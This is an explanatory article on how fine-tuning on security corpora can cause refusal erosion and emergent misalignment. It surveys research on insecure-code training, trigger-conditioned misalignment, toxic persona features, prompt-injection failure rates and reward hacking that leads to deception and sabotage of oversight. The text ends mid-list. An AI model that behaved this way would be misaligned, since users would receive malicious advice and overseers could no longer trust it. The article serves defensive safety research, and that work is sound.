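# Fine-Tuning Language Models Safely on Vulnerability Data, Exploit Writeups and Other Deliberately Flawed Examples

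## What security training data contains and how it can change a model

Large language models can find, explain and repair security flaws in software, and developers make them better at this by training them on examples of flaws. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's owner did not intend, such as reading a private file. An exploit is a method or code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A security corpus is a training set of material such as vulnerable code, exploit writeups, analyses of malicious software and solutions to security puzzles.

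Training on some of this material can change how a model behaves on topics unrelated to security. In February 2025, researchers at the nonprofit Truthful AI and several other institutions reported that a model they had trained to write insecure code without telling the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous advice in reply to ordinary questions. Developers who need security data therefore have to decide which examples to keep, how to present them, what else to train on and how to test the result.

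### The main kinds of security corpus

Some of the corpora below come from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable practice systems to find a hidden string called the flag. Players often publish how they did it.

| Corpus | A typical record | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | A request for code that accepts only a company's own web addresses, and an answer whose check is too loose | The flaw itself |
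| Labelled code | A function from an open-source program, with the label "vulnerable" or "safe" | A verdict |
| Annotated flaws | A function, then a paragraph on which input it fails to check and why that matters | An explanation |
| Fix pairs | A file before and after a security patch | A repair |
| Exploit and capture-the-flag writeups | A player's account of a practice puzzle, from first look to flag | The steps of a solved exercise |
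| Malware analyses | An analyst's notes on which files a malicious program changes and which servers it contacts | An explanation |

The web-address record is a real example from the dataset behind the 2025 finding, reprinted by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Almost any of these corpora could contain the same loose check, but they differ in whether the model reads the flaw or has to write it.

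That difference matters because of how supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works. SFT starts from a model that has already learned language from an enormous body of text (pre-training) and then learned to act as a helpful assistant (post-training). Each new record is a prompt with an answer. The training program adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability it gives to each token (a word or part of one) of the answer. Formally, it minimises −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt and yₜ is the t-th token of the answer. The sum often covers only the answer, as in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). A run can also be short. Schreiber and Goldstein trained on 5,400 coding examples in 43 weight updates.

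A model trained to give verdicts receives vulnerable code as input, while a model trained on insecure answers learns to produce it. Early evidence suggested that the second kind of training is the dangerous one. When the 2025 study was under review at *Nature*, the researchers told the referees, in the published *Peer Review File*, that all the datasets then known to cause broad misbehaviour paired innocuous requests with answers that were harmful or had negative associations. Verdicts and repairs do not fit that description, and exploit writeups fit it only in part, since the user has usually asked for the exploit. But the pattern comes only from datasets that people had thought to try, and at least one result fits it poorly. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, but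 the most upvoted ones also did, to a lesser degree.

### The insecure-code experiment

The Truthful AI researchers found the original result by accident while studying whether models can describe habits they picked up in training. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they asked a model they had fine-tuned on insecure code to rate the security of its own code, and it answered 15 out of 100. They then asked it to rate its own alignment, roughly how well its behaviour fits human intentions and values. It answered 40, and they decided to investigate further.

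The study that followed, *Emergent Misalignment* by Betley, Tan and colleagues, used 6,000 coding tasks adapted from an existing dataset. In each record, a user who is apparently a novice asks for something simple in Python, such as a function that copies a file. The answer is code with an undisclosed security hole. To keep the text from revealing the flaw, the researchers removed all comments, inspected variable names and searched for security keywords, according to the *Peer Review File*. The word "exploit" does not occur in the dataset, and "payload" occurs five times, each time inside an ordinary function call.

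The main control used the same procedure with secure code as the answers, which separates the effect of the flaws from the effect of fine-tuning on code. Another control kept the insecure answers, but the user asked for insecure code and gave a reason, such as a security class. The researchers also compared a "jailbroken" model, which they had fine-tuned to accept harmful requests.

The researchers then asked each model eight open-ended questions, none of them about code. These are still the usual questions for testing EM. In one, the user offers to grant the model a wish. In others, the user asks how to make a quick buck or says they feel bored. Because models give varied answers, the researchers asked each question repeatedly. GPT-4o acted as judge and scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and, separately, for coherence. The researchers instructed it to ignore correctness when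 scoring coherence, so a wrong or cruel answer can still score 100 if it makes sense as a reply. They dropped incoherent answers and reported what share of the rest the judge found misaligned. They acknowledge that the judge is noisy, but its scores broadly agreed with their own readings, with some failures.

After fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to a summary of the published results in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It gave misaligned answers to the eight questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. The secure-code control and the version with a stated reason gave almost no misaligned answers. On a wider set of 48 questions, which the researchers had fixed in advance, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time. The way the eight questions were chosen is one of several problems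 with using them as a test.

Betley and colleagues also repeated the experiment with open models. One of these, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct from Alibaba Cloud, showed the effect less cleanly, becoming more incoherent than GPT-4o as misalignment appeared. One referee pointed out that every model except GPT-4o had misalignment rates of around 3% or less on the 48 questions. The researchers responded with results from GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, which had much higher rates than GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of OpenAI's smaller models, showed a weaker effect.

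Later replications support the basic contrast. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the secure and insecure training on four models and reported mean alignment scores on the EM questions. After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 fell from 93.3 to 41.9, GPT-4o from 93.2 to 67.7, Qwen3 from 93.1 to 61.0, and Qwen3.5 from 88.8 to 53.5. Secure code did not harm the two GPT models, but it lowered Qwen3's score by 11 points and Qwen3.5's by about 5. Some of the damage in the Qwen models evidently comes from fine-tuning itself, so a comparison of scores only before and after insecure training would wrongly attribute all of it to the flaws.

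The effect also appears in fewer models than early coverage suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained separate versions of 12 open models on insecure and secure code, using two random seeds for each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which were among the largest, became significantly more misaligned on both seeds than the versions trained on secure code.

*Nature* published the study in January 2026 under the title *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

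### Refusal erosion, emergent misalignment and conditional misalignment

One of the *Nature* referees thought the finding unsurprising because earlier research had located a single direction in models' internal activity that governs refusal, so a narrow dataset might well switch refusal off everywhere. The researchers replied that this confuses two behaviors. Refusals protect against misuse by malicious users, whereas their model produced malicious content for users who had not asked for it. Both the experiments and the tests distinguish between these behaviors.

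*Refusal erosion* means that a model complies more readily with harmful or adversarial requests after fine-tuning. Developers can test for it by comparing how often the model complies with such requests before and after training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which small amounts of adversarial data, or even benign data, were enough to cause refusal erosion.

*Emergent misalignment* (EM) is broad bad behaviour on unrelated prompts after training on a narrow set of deliberately flawed examples. Testers check for it by asking the model harmless questions from outside the training domain and comparing its answers with those of a matched control. Schreiber and Goldstein define EM more precisely, saying that a model shows it if the version trained on insecure code is significantly more misaligned than the version trained on secure code.

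A model can comply with harmful requests without giving malicious answers to innocuous questions, and the reverse is also possible. In a talk on the *Emergent Misalignment* results, Evans (2025), one of the researchers, reported that the insecure-code model "mostly refuses harmful requests". It declined, for example, when asked for a napalm recipe. The jailbroken model was more willing to comply with such requests, but it gave malicious answers to innocuous questions such as "What's your wish?" far less often. A developer who checked only refusals would have passed the insecure-code model and missed its malicious answers.

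*Conditional misalignment* is EM that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data or the instructions used in training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) named it in *Conditional misalignment*. They test for it by asking the same harmless questions twice, once plainly and once with a cue, a feature of the prompt that triggers the behaviour. A model is conditionally misaligned if it shows no misalignment on the plain questions but does on the cued ones. For models trained on insecure code, the cue is an instruction to fill in a template and return the answer as a Python string.

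The first experiment already included cases where misalignment appeared only in response to certain cues. GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless the researchers asked it for code. In another variant, they trained a model to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase, and it gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present. This is worrying for a security model because the likely cues are code and code-like formats, which its users will send all day.

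Refusal erosion is harder to judge in this setting than in others, because a security assistant has to discuss attacks that a general chatbot might decline to discuss. Some extra compliance may therefore be what the developer wanted. That does not excuse harmful advice unrelated to security, such as telling a bored user to take expired medication.

### Why narrow training spreads

In his talk, Evans informally explained why training on undisclosed insecure code can make an assistant malicious more generally. A malicious assistant is more likely than a well-meaning one to write insecure code without disclosing it, so each training step can improve the fit a little by making the assistant more malicious. Malice confined to coding questions would fit the data just as well, but every example shows bad behaviour, so none of them discourages general malice.

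In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of separate features, many of which a person can interpret. They looked for features that became more active after training on bad code or bad advice, then tested them by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature while the model runs. The most effective one responds in ordinary text to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature also cleanly separated the aligned from the misaligned models that they examined. They propose that a model learns many personas, or characters, in pre-training, and that fine-tuning on flawed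 answers strengthens a bad persona because that persona makes those answers more probable.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and a search of a million web documents traced the features to stories about villains and domination. Evidence from training also suggests that a model may associate bad behavior with a character. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, which had only been pre-trained, on insecure code under two sets of speaker labels. The chance of a misaligned answer was 58% when the code's author was labeled "Assistant" and under 6% when the author was labeled "User_2".

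Steering is good causal evidence that such features can produce and suppress the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the whole model has become malicious, and Li and colleagues argue that it has not. They measured how far each of several hundred test prompts lay from the training data in the original model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, models gave worse answers to nearer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern like this. Li and colleagues also extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers in the medical model rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing a universal direction should have lowered them. It seems most likely that persona features are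 real and that the training data determines which prompts bring them out, which would also help explain conditional misalignment.

*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) addresses the second half of Evans's account, why the model does not keep its bad behaviour to code. According to Zhang and colleagues, the paper uses measures of efficiency and stability to show that training reaches the general solution much more easily than the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by training one model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, but no run learned the task as well as the others while staying meaningfully better aligned. That is consistent with the claim, though it covers only one model and one dataset, and the runs may all have reached the same solution. The claim also fits a finding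 by Wang and colleagues that reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer and no text to imitate, produced EM too when the score rewarded bad answers.

A competing explanation is that fine-tuning adds nothing new and only erodes the earlier alignment training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the aligned model and the aligned model after insecure-code training. The base and insecure versions assigned similarly high probability to a murderous answer to the wish question, while the aligned version suppressed it. Giordani also found that training on identical insecure code moved the weights in different, often opposing directions depending on whether the user had given an educational reason, but the persona account also predicts this. The paper does not claim definitive causal proof. Schreiber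 and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more (r = −0.60). They acknowledge that this could reflect general sensitivity to fine-tuning. It could also arise because models that start out better aligned have more room to get worse.

The main problem for the erosion account is that EM also appears in models that had little or nothing to erode. Wang and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. That version was still a trained assistant, so base models are stronger counterexamples. With the "Assistant" label, base models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 58% of the time, compared with under 3% for secure code. Evans warned, however, that these models answer everything with code unless the question itself is in a coding format, so tests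 on them stay close to the training data. Erosion seems to fairly describe what any fine-tuning can do, including the points that Qwen3 lost after training on secure code, but it does much less to explain the gap between secure and insecure code.

None of this is settled. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that an apparently instant cure for misalignment was largely an artefact of answer length in the training data, which shows how easily surface features can be mistaken for deep ones. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), the competing explanations still cannot be tested against one another, partly because they come from different training setups.

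## What has happened when models were trained on real security data

The insecure-code dataset contains only flawed answers, whereas a company training a security model would use a mix of threat reports, vulnerability records, exploit descriptions and puzzle solutions. Few groups have published tests of how such material affects a model's behaviour. Researchers at the University of Kent ran the most direct tests. They found that models became much easier to manipulate after training on a large security dataset, but they did not test for EM.

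### CyberLLMInstruct and a repeat by the same group

In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) assembled 54,928 instructions with answers and fine-tuned seven open models on them. The models ranged from Phi 3 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), to Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion. The researchers drew on standards documents, research papers, a public database of known vulnerabilities, capture-the-flag challenges, phishing campaigns, malware code and known exploits. Malware makes up 35% of the records, and phishing and other social engineering another 25%. The first author checked a random sample by hand, and GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro polished the wording. In a stage called "security alignment", the researchers deliberately included malicious prompts that would strain a model's safeguards.

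The researchers measured safety with DeepEval, an open-source testing tool. It covered 25 weaknesses and attacked each in 11 ways, such as encoding a request so a filter would miss it or spreading it over several turns of conversation. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the attacks, and GPT-4o scored the responses from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure). The researchers grouped the scores under ten headings from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks. One is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a model's input to override its instructions.

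Every model's scores fell in every category. On prompt injection, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell the most, from 0.95 to 0.15, and Phi 3 Mini's fell the least, from 0.88 to 0.40. Model size alone does not explain the differences, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama ended slightly below the 70-billion-parameter one.

The models did learn about security. On an 80-question version of CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 81.25% to 92.5%, the best result of the seven models. The average gain was about 27 points on those 80 questions but only 14 on the full set of 10,000. Some of the gain may come from learning to answer in a form the scoring program could read, since Phi 3 Mini started at 5%, well below the score expected from guessing.

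ElZemity and colleagues describe these results as a trade-off between performance and safety. The experiment cannot quite show that, because they did not train a comparison model on the same amount of harmless data. Each model also saw about 549,000 examples, counting repeats over ten passes through the dataset, which is roughly a hundred times as many as in the runs by Schreiber and Goldstein. Since even benign fine-tuning can weaken refusals, the malicious records may have caused all of the damage or only part of it, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the benign and malicious records.

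In *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) repeated the experiment on four models with a different testing tool, garak, an open-source program from NVIDIA that runs fixed sets of test prompts called probes. This time they made three passes through the training data and averaged the results of five test runs. Mistral 7B's failure rate on prompt injection rose from 9.1% to 68.7%, and the other three models did about as badly.

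The OWASP headings are a poor guide to the probes' content. The table gives examples, with the range of failure rates across the four models.

| Heading | Examples of what the probes ask for | Failures before training | Failures after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Obeying encoded or hidden instructions | 7.8–9.5% | 63.2–72.0% |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Completing passages from newspapers and novels | 15.4–19.0% | 55.6–63.0% |
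| Data and model poisoning | Malware, toxic text | 11.8–14.0% | 69.5–75.0% |
| Improper output handling | Help with malicious acts, slurs | 8.4–10.0% | 48.5–53.0% |
| Excessive agency | Repeating strings that attack a database | 12.8–15.5% | 61.8–66.0% |
| Embedding weaknesses | Questions about prime numbers and graphs | 20.0–22.8% | 61.9–68.0% |
| Misinformation | Support for false claims, code that uses nonexistent software packages | 14.9–17.6% | 72.9–77.5% |

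(The paper's text gives 77.5% as a prompt-injection result, but in its own table that figure belongs to misinformation.)

The rise in failures on the malware and hidden-instruction probes is consistent with refusal erosion. But failures also rose by more than 40 points on the questions about prime numbers, which test whether the model answers correctly. The training therefore seems to have done some general damage as well, or at least to have made the models more likely to accept whatever a prompt assumes. The fine-tuned models also took longer to complete the tests, which ElZemity and colleagues attribute to fuller answers where the original models had refused quickly.

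They call the repeat independent validation. It used a new tool and one new model, but the same group ran it on the same dataset, and again no model was trained on harmless data for comparison. In one useful comparison, models trained on a version of the records reworded to include warnings failed far less often. This suggests that the amount of training was not the whole cause, although the models may also have learned caution directly from the warnings.

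Neither paper provides evidence about emergent misalignment. Most of their test prompts try to trick the model or get it to do something harmful, so a model could fail most of them and still give sensible advice to a user who says they feel bored.

The two papers also describe the dataset's harmful content differently. The first says the dataset "intentionally includes directly malicious content" and lists malware code among its sources, but later says the malicious samples are in "benign pseudocode form". The second calls the data "pseudo-malicious" and says it contains step-by-step descriptions and pseudocode "without actual harmful code". If the second paper is right, descriptions of attacks were enough to cause the damage, and filtering out working malware would not have prevented it. The dataset is public, so inspecting it could settle the question.

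### How far emergent misalignment from insecure code reaches

The best evidence on emergent misalignment still comes from purpose-built flawed data, and the size of the effect varies a great deal between models. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time after training on insecure code. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that nine open models in a 2025 study by Dickson did so only 0.68% of the time after such training, compared with 0.07% without it. The rate doubled when Dickson asked for answers in a structured data format.

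The rate of bad answers rose nearly tenfold, from 0.07% to 0.68%, but is still about seven in a thousand. The increase may overstate the effect of the flaws, because the baseline is the original models rather than models trained on secure code.

Model size may explain part of the gap. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models deteriorated more after insecure-code training (r = 0.67 across 13 models), but models above 200 billion parameters drive that correlation, and Dickson's models had between 1 and 32 billion. Within Dickson's range, larger models were if anything less misaligned, but that trend was not statistically significant, and the study had only about a 49% chance of detecting a real one. Schreiber and Goldstein think both sets of results are consistent with a size threshold somewhere above the range Dickson tested. One weakness in their analysis is that OpenAI has not disclosed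 GPT-4o's size, so they use an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters.

If there is a threshold, it seems to apply to insecure code in particular and not to EM in general. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which the mid-sized Qwen3-32B showed no EM after training on insecure code, but its misaligned answers reached about 42% after training on bad medical advice. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became significantly misaligned, compared with 28% of their insecure-code runs.

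Two studies that Schreiber and Goldstein summarise suggest that bad security advice causes more misalignment than bad code. Chua and colleagues found stronger emergent misalignment from medical and security data than from code. Afonin and colleagues put flawed examples in the prompt instead of training on them. Models gave misaligned answers between 2% and 17% of the time with medical and security examples, and never with insecure code. Kaplan describes a ranking of training topics across six models by Nghiem and colleagues, in which bad medical advice and risky financial advice were among the most harmful.

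Code's low position may be partly due to how the models were trained and tested. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance, and all eight caused more misalignment than insecure code. They do not think this reflects anything special about code, because they generated all the advice by one method and the code by another, and because their code-trained models tended to answer unrelated questions with more code, which the grader does not count as misaligned. The same habit could lower code's score in other studies. The score for medical advice could instead be too high, because many test questions are about safety and harm, and the model was trained to be reckless about patients' safety.

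The plain-English questions and answers in a security corpus deserve at least as much review as the code. Training on a wrong answer about whether to install an update might well do more harm than training on a function with a loose check. Nobody has yet shown this with ordinary errors, though, because the security advice in these studies was deliberately bad.

### Flaws that programmers wrote by accident

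Most vulnerable code in a real corpus comes from programmers' mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested whether training on such code also causes EM. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul, a collection of code from public repositories. The functions came without prompts, so GPT-4o wrote a request for each. It also ranked the functions, and the researchers kept those it judged most insecure. As a control, they used 6,000 secure functions from the same collection. They made similar comparisons with human-written answers to math problems and general questions.

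Misalignment was below 1% for every dataset when the researchers counted only versions of the models that were still reasonably coherent, with no more than 5% of answers incoherent, or 15% on a looser measure. Before this filtering, misalignment scores were moderate to high and looked like emergent misalignment, but they rose together with incoherence.

There was other evidence against emergent misalignment. Models trained on flawed human data were only slightly worse than those trained on good human data, and not consistently so. The "toxic persona" feature was not very active in these models. Some of the oddest answers came from models trained on harmless material. One model fine-tuned only on ordinary Python functions advised a user to keep a neighbour off the lawn by urinating on it every morning "to assert dominance".

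The researchers suspect that models become incoherent and misaligned because they are trained to imitate text unlike anything they would write themselves. In support of this, they had GPT-4o make minimal edits to the human answers in four of the datasets. Many of the changes were hard to spot, but models trained on the edited versions were less incoherent and less misaligned.

This is probably the most reassuring result for developers who want to train on real vulnerable code. It also fits Evans's explanation for EM, because whoever wrote a flawed function in a public repository is much more likely to have been careless or rushed than malicious.

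This result comes from a single model and may not apply to longer training. Incoherence appeared after only 5 to 10 weight updates, so the coherent versions may have had very little training. Wang and colleagues say they cannot rule out true EM from human-written data, especially if the data is more clearly malicious or the model has not had reinforcement learning.

Their results were less comforting for a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request. This model was already misaligned on 7% of the test answers, mostly in a few narrow areas such as self-harm and insults. Fine-tuning on human-written data, whether benign or vulnerable, raised its misalignment to as much as three times the original level, and the model stayed coherent. The misaligned answers were still mainly of the same kinds as before. A security company might well start from a model with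 few refusals, since an ordinary one may decline to discuss attacks. If so, it should check which kinds of misaligned answers the model gives before fine-tuning as well as after.

### What developers of security models have published

Several groups have published fairly detailed recipes for security models. *PRIMUS* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the Primus datasets, released by the security company Trend Micro. *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) presents an open assistant and summarises what Cisco has said about its own model, Foundation-Sec. Researchers at Amazon and Monash University trained models to solve capture-the-flag puzzles in two projects. They used simulated attempts at puzzles in *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and real attempts in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

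| Project | Starting model | What went into training |
|---|---|---|
| Primus | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.57 billion tokens of security text from the web; 191 million tokens of curated text, about half of it vulnerability entries; 835 instruction examples; 2,402 worked solutions to threat-analysis questions |
| Foundation-Sec | Llama 3.1 8B Base | 5.1 billion tokens of security text; about 28,000 instruction examples |
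| RedSage | Qwen3 8B Base | 11.7 billion tokens of web text, some of it general; 850 million tokens from chosen security sources; 266,180 generated conversations; general instruction and preference data |
| Cyber-Zero | Qwen3 and two related model families | 9,464 simulated attempts, based on 6,188 writeups |
| CTF-Dojo | Qwen3 | 486 successful attempts at 274 puzzles |

Primus, Foundation-Sec and RedSage are general assistants for security work. Much of their training is continued pre-training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary documents about security. Unlike the insecure-code records, these documents don't show an assistant failing a user.

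The three differ more in what they teach the model to write. The security tasks among Primus's instruction examples are defensive, such as explaining an alert, analysing a suspicious command or fixing a risky configuration file. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged them so that the researchers could discard unhelpful ones. By contrast, about 15% of RedSage's generated conversations teach offensive skills, drawing on penetration-testing writeups, hacking tutorials and collections of attack strings. Foundation-Sec's balance of offence and defence is harder to judge because Cisco has not released the dataset.

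RedSage also differs from the Kent experiments in that it was trained on more than security data. ElZemity and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the security dataset alone. Suryanto and colleagues first taught a base model security, then mixed the security conversations with general instruction data, and finished with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Because a base model has few refusals to lose, it is more useful to check whether the later stages taught the model to refuse where it should than to look for refusal erosion.

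Both teams took steps to preserve general ability. Suryanto and colleagues mixed general educational text into the pre-training data at a ratio of 30% to keep the model from forgetting general knowledge. Yu and colleagues included 339 general conversations among their instruction examples and merged one version of the model with the original Llama, so that it would still follow instructions well. These steps might also protect a model's refusals, but the researchers don't give that as a reason for them.

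Their main results also measure ability. Yu and colleagues use seven cybersecurity benchmarks. Suryanto and colleagues use their own benchmark, other security benchmarks and general ones, and report gains of up to 5.59 points on security and 5.05 on general tasks. A model can score well on these tests whether its refusals are strong or weak. The Kent models, for example, gained security knowledge while their resistance to attack fell sharply.

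The two capture-the-flag projects are closer to actual exploit training, since the model learns to carry out an attack step by step. Cyber-Zero starts from public writeups but does not train the model on them directly. Most of the practice systems are no longer running, so the researchers used two copies of the model DeepSeek-V3 to simulate the attempts. One copy acted as the contestant and was given only the puzzle. The other imitated the computer receiving the contestant's commands. It was also given the writeup and the flag, which helped it produce plausible output and provide a hint when the contestant got stuck. The researchers kept the attempts that ended with the right flag.

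CTF-Dojo uses 658 working practice systems built from an archive at Arizona State University. Models saw writeups only as hints while attempting the puzzles, and the researchers removed the hints before training. They kept at most two solutions per puzzle so that easy puzzles would not dominate the training data.

Both methods improved the largest Qwen3 model in these experiments. Averaged over three benchmarks, it solved 22.0% of puzzles before training, 33.4% after Cyber-Zero and 31.9% after CTF-Dojo, which used about a twentieth as many examples as Cyber-Zero. If more security training erodes refusals further, training on a small set of verified solutions could be a safer way to gain most of the same skill, but neither project measured this.

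The main text of each paper reports no test of refusals or EM. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge in Cyber-Zero that others could use the same capabilities to attack real systems, and they give a similar warning in CTF-Dojo. Those warnings concern what people might do with the models, not whether training changes how the models treat ordinary users.

The lack of a test is not evidence either way. Training on these records may cause little EM, because the model is attacking a practice system as instructed and deceives nobody. It may also erode refusals, as happened with CyberLLMInstruct, though that dataset covered phishing and malware as well as puzzles. Running garak and the EM questions on the released models, before and after training, would answer much of this with modest effort.

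More recent work is moving away from writeups altogether. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 81 papers on systems that use language models to probe networks and software for weaknesses. One early model in the survey, Cipher, was trained on 300 writeups, while several later ones use reinforcement learning on capture-the-flag puzzles. The survey names three linked challenges for the field: unreliable evaluation, poor performance on attacks with many stages and a shortage of good training data. None of these concerns side effects on a model's behaviour outside security.

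With reinforcement learning, a developer has no written answers to inspect for flaws, and the main worry is that the model will cheat to earn its reward. Kaplan cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned on six evaluations, including one for sabotage. Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect when they trained GPT-4o and o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, to cheat on coding tasks. Both models scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment, but they became more deceptive about their tool use and more willing to sabotage oversight.

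## Screening the data before training

In supervised fine-tuning, developers can read the answers before a model learns from them, but checking them for harmful content is a poor screen. The insecure-code records look like ordinary programming help, and a careful writeup of a practice attack looks alarming. Developers can instead sort records by what the model has to write, or try to predict the effect of training from both the data and the model.

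### Sorting records by what the model has to write

A model learns different things from reading a flaw and from writing one, so the easiest check is to see whether the flaw is in a record's prompt or its answer. For example, a login page that inserts user input directly into a database query could be in the prompt, with an explanation of the mistake as the answer, or it could be the answer itself. A keyword search would find both records, so it can't separate them.

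Some records are hard to classify, such as exploit writeups that the user asked for. When a record pairs flawed code with its fixed version, the model learns to repair code only if the fixed version is the answer. Continued pre-training doesn't separate prompts from answers, so the model also learns to write any flaws in the documents.

To test directly whether sorting matters, researchers could train one model to write a set of flaws and another to detect or repair the same flaws, then ask both the EM questions. No such experiment seems to be public. Two projects have suitable data but use it to make models write safer code. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) pairs a secure and an insecure program for each request. The first stage of training teaches the model to describe the security issue and then write the secure program, and the second teaches it to prefer that program to the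 insecure one. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) fine-tunes two copies of a model on the same requests, one with secure answers and one with vulnerable answers, then subtracts from the first copy some of what the second learned. Anyone with both copies could ask them the EM questions, but because both were trained to write code, the result would show the effect of flawed answers, not the difference between learning to write flaws and learning to spot them.

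Schreiber and Goldstein measured broad behaviour after training on insecure code. The largest change was on a deception test, where misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points, compared with 13.4 on their general alignment test. They take this as a hint that the model treats writing insecure code without saying so as a kind of deception. If they are right, a developer should also check whether each training answer discloses its flaw.

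The closest evidence on sorting comes from an experiment with no training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) placed harmful answers in a model's prompt and found that broad misalignment rose when the prompt presented them as behaviour to continue rather than as evidence to consult. The size of the effect depended on the model and the content. This distinction is roughly the one between writing a flaw and reading one, but a model may not learn from training records the way it responds to a prompt.

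Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the human-written web documents that they had linked to misaligned persona features, and this was not enough to cause emergent misalignment. When a language model turned the same content into instructions and answers, training on it did clearly shift behaviour, even in other models. They suspect that the question-and-answer structure or the model-written phrasing caused the difference. A raw exploit writeup may therefore be less risky than the same writeup rewritten as an assistant's answer, which is how RedSage's developers made many of their training conversations. It is only a guess that the result applies to exploit writeups, because the documents were about villains and domination, not software.

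Security as a topic may not do much harm by itself. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 476 cybersecurity records. The sample record they print describes Android malware in the prompt and recommends defences in the answer. Three automated attacks on the model's refusals succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, up from 18.8% before training. If each attack used 80 prompts, as the percentages suggest, the rise is seven more successes in 240 attempts. Training on legal questions also raised the rate to 21.7%, and ordinary instructions raised it to 20.4%. Two sets of harmful answers raised it to 42.5% and 61.7%. Pandey and colleagues found little change on tests of traits such as toxicity and honesty. These results fit the idea that answers matter more than topic, but 476 records is very few compared with the 54,928 in CyberLLMInstruct.

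Sorting is worth doing because it takes little effort and fits what researchers know about emergent misalignment. It can't be the only check, because it would pass, for example, the popular chemistry answers that misaligned Zhang and colleagues' models.

### Forecasting misbehaviour from the dataset

Before paying for a training run, a developer would like to know how likely the dataset is to cause trouble. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about this risk. Each question is whether training a particular model on a particular dataset will make one type of failure more common, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure.

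To find the right answers, the researchers trained the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each type of failure. Exactly one option per question was misaligned, and each model answered every question 20 times. A failure counted as having emerged if the model picked the misaligned option significantly more often than before training and the increase was larger than the same model's usual drift after training on harmless questions and answers. The second condition serves the same purpose as the secure-code control in the EM experiments.

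Their forecasting method has three steps:

1. An auditor model, GPT-5, searches and samples the dataset, typically reading 100 to 200 of its 1,000 rows. It writes a report of at most 200 words on any corrupting patterns and how common they are.
2. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the report and some raw rows. For each type of failure, it scores from 0 to 100 how coherently the data pushes a model towards that failure.
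3. A logistic regression, a simple formula fitted to past training runs, turns four signals into a probability.

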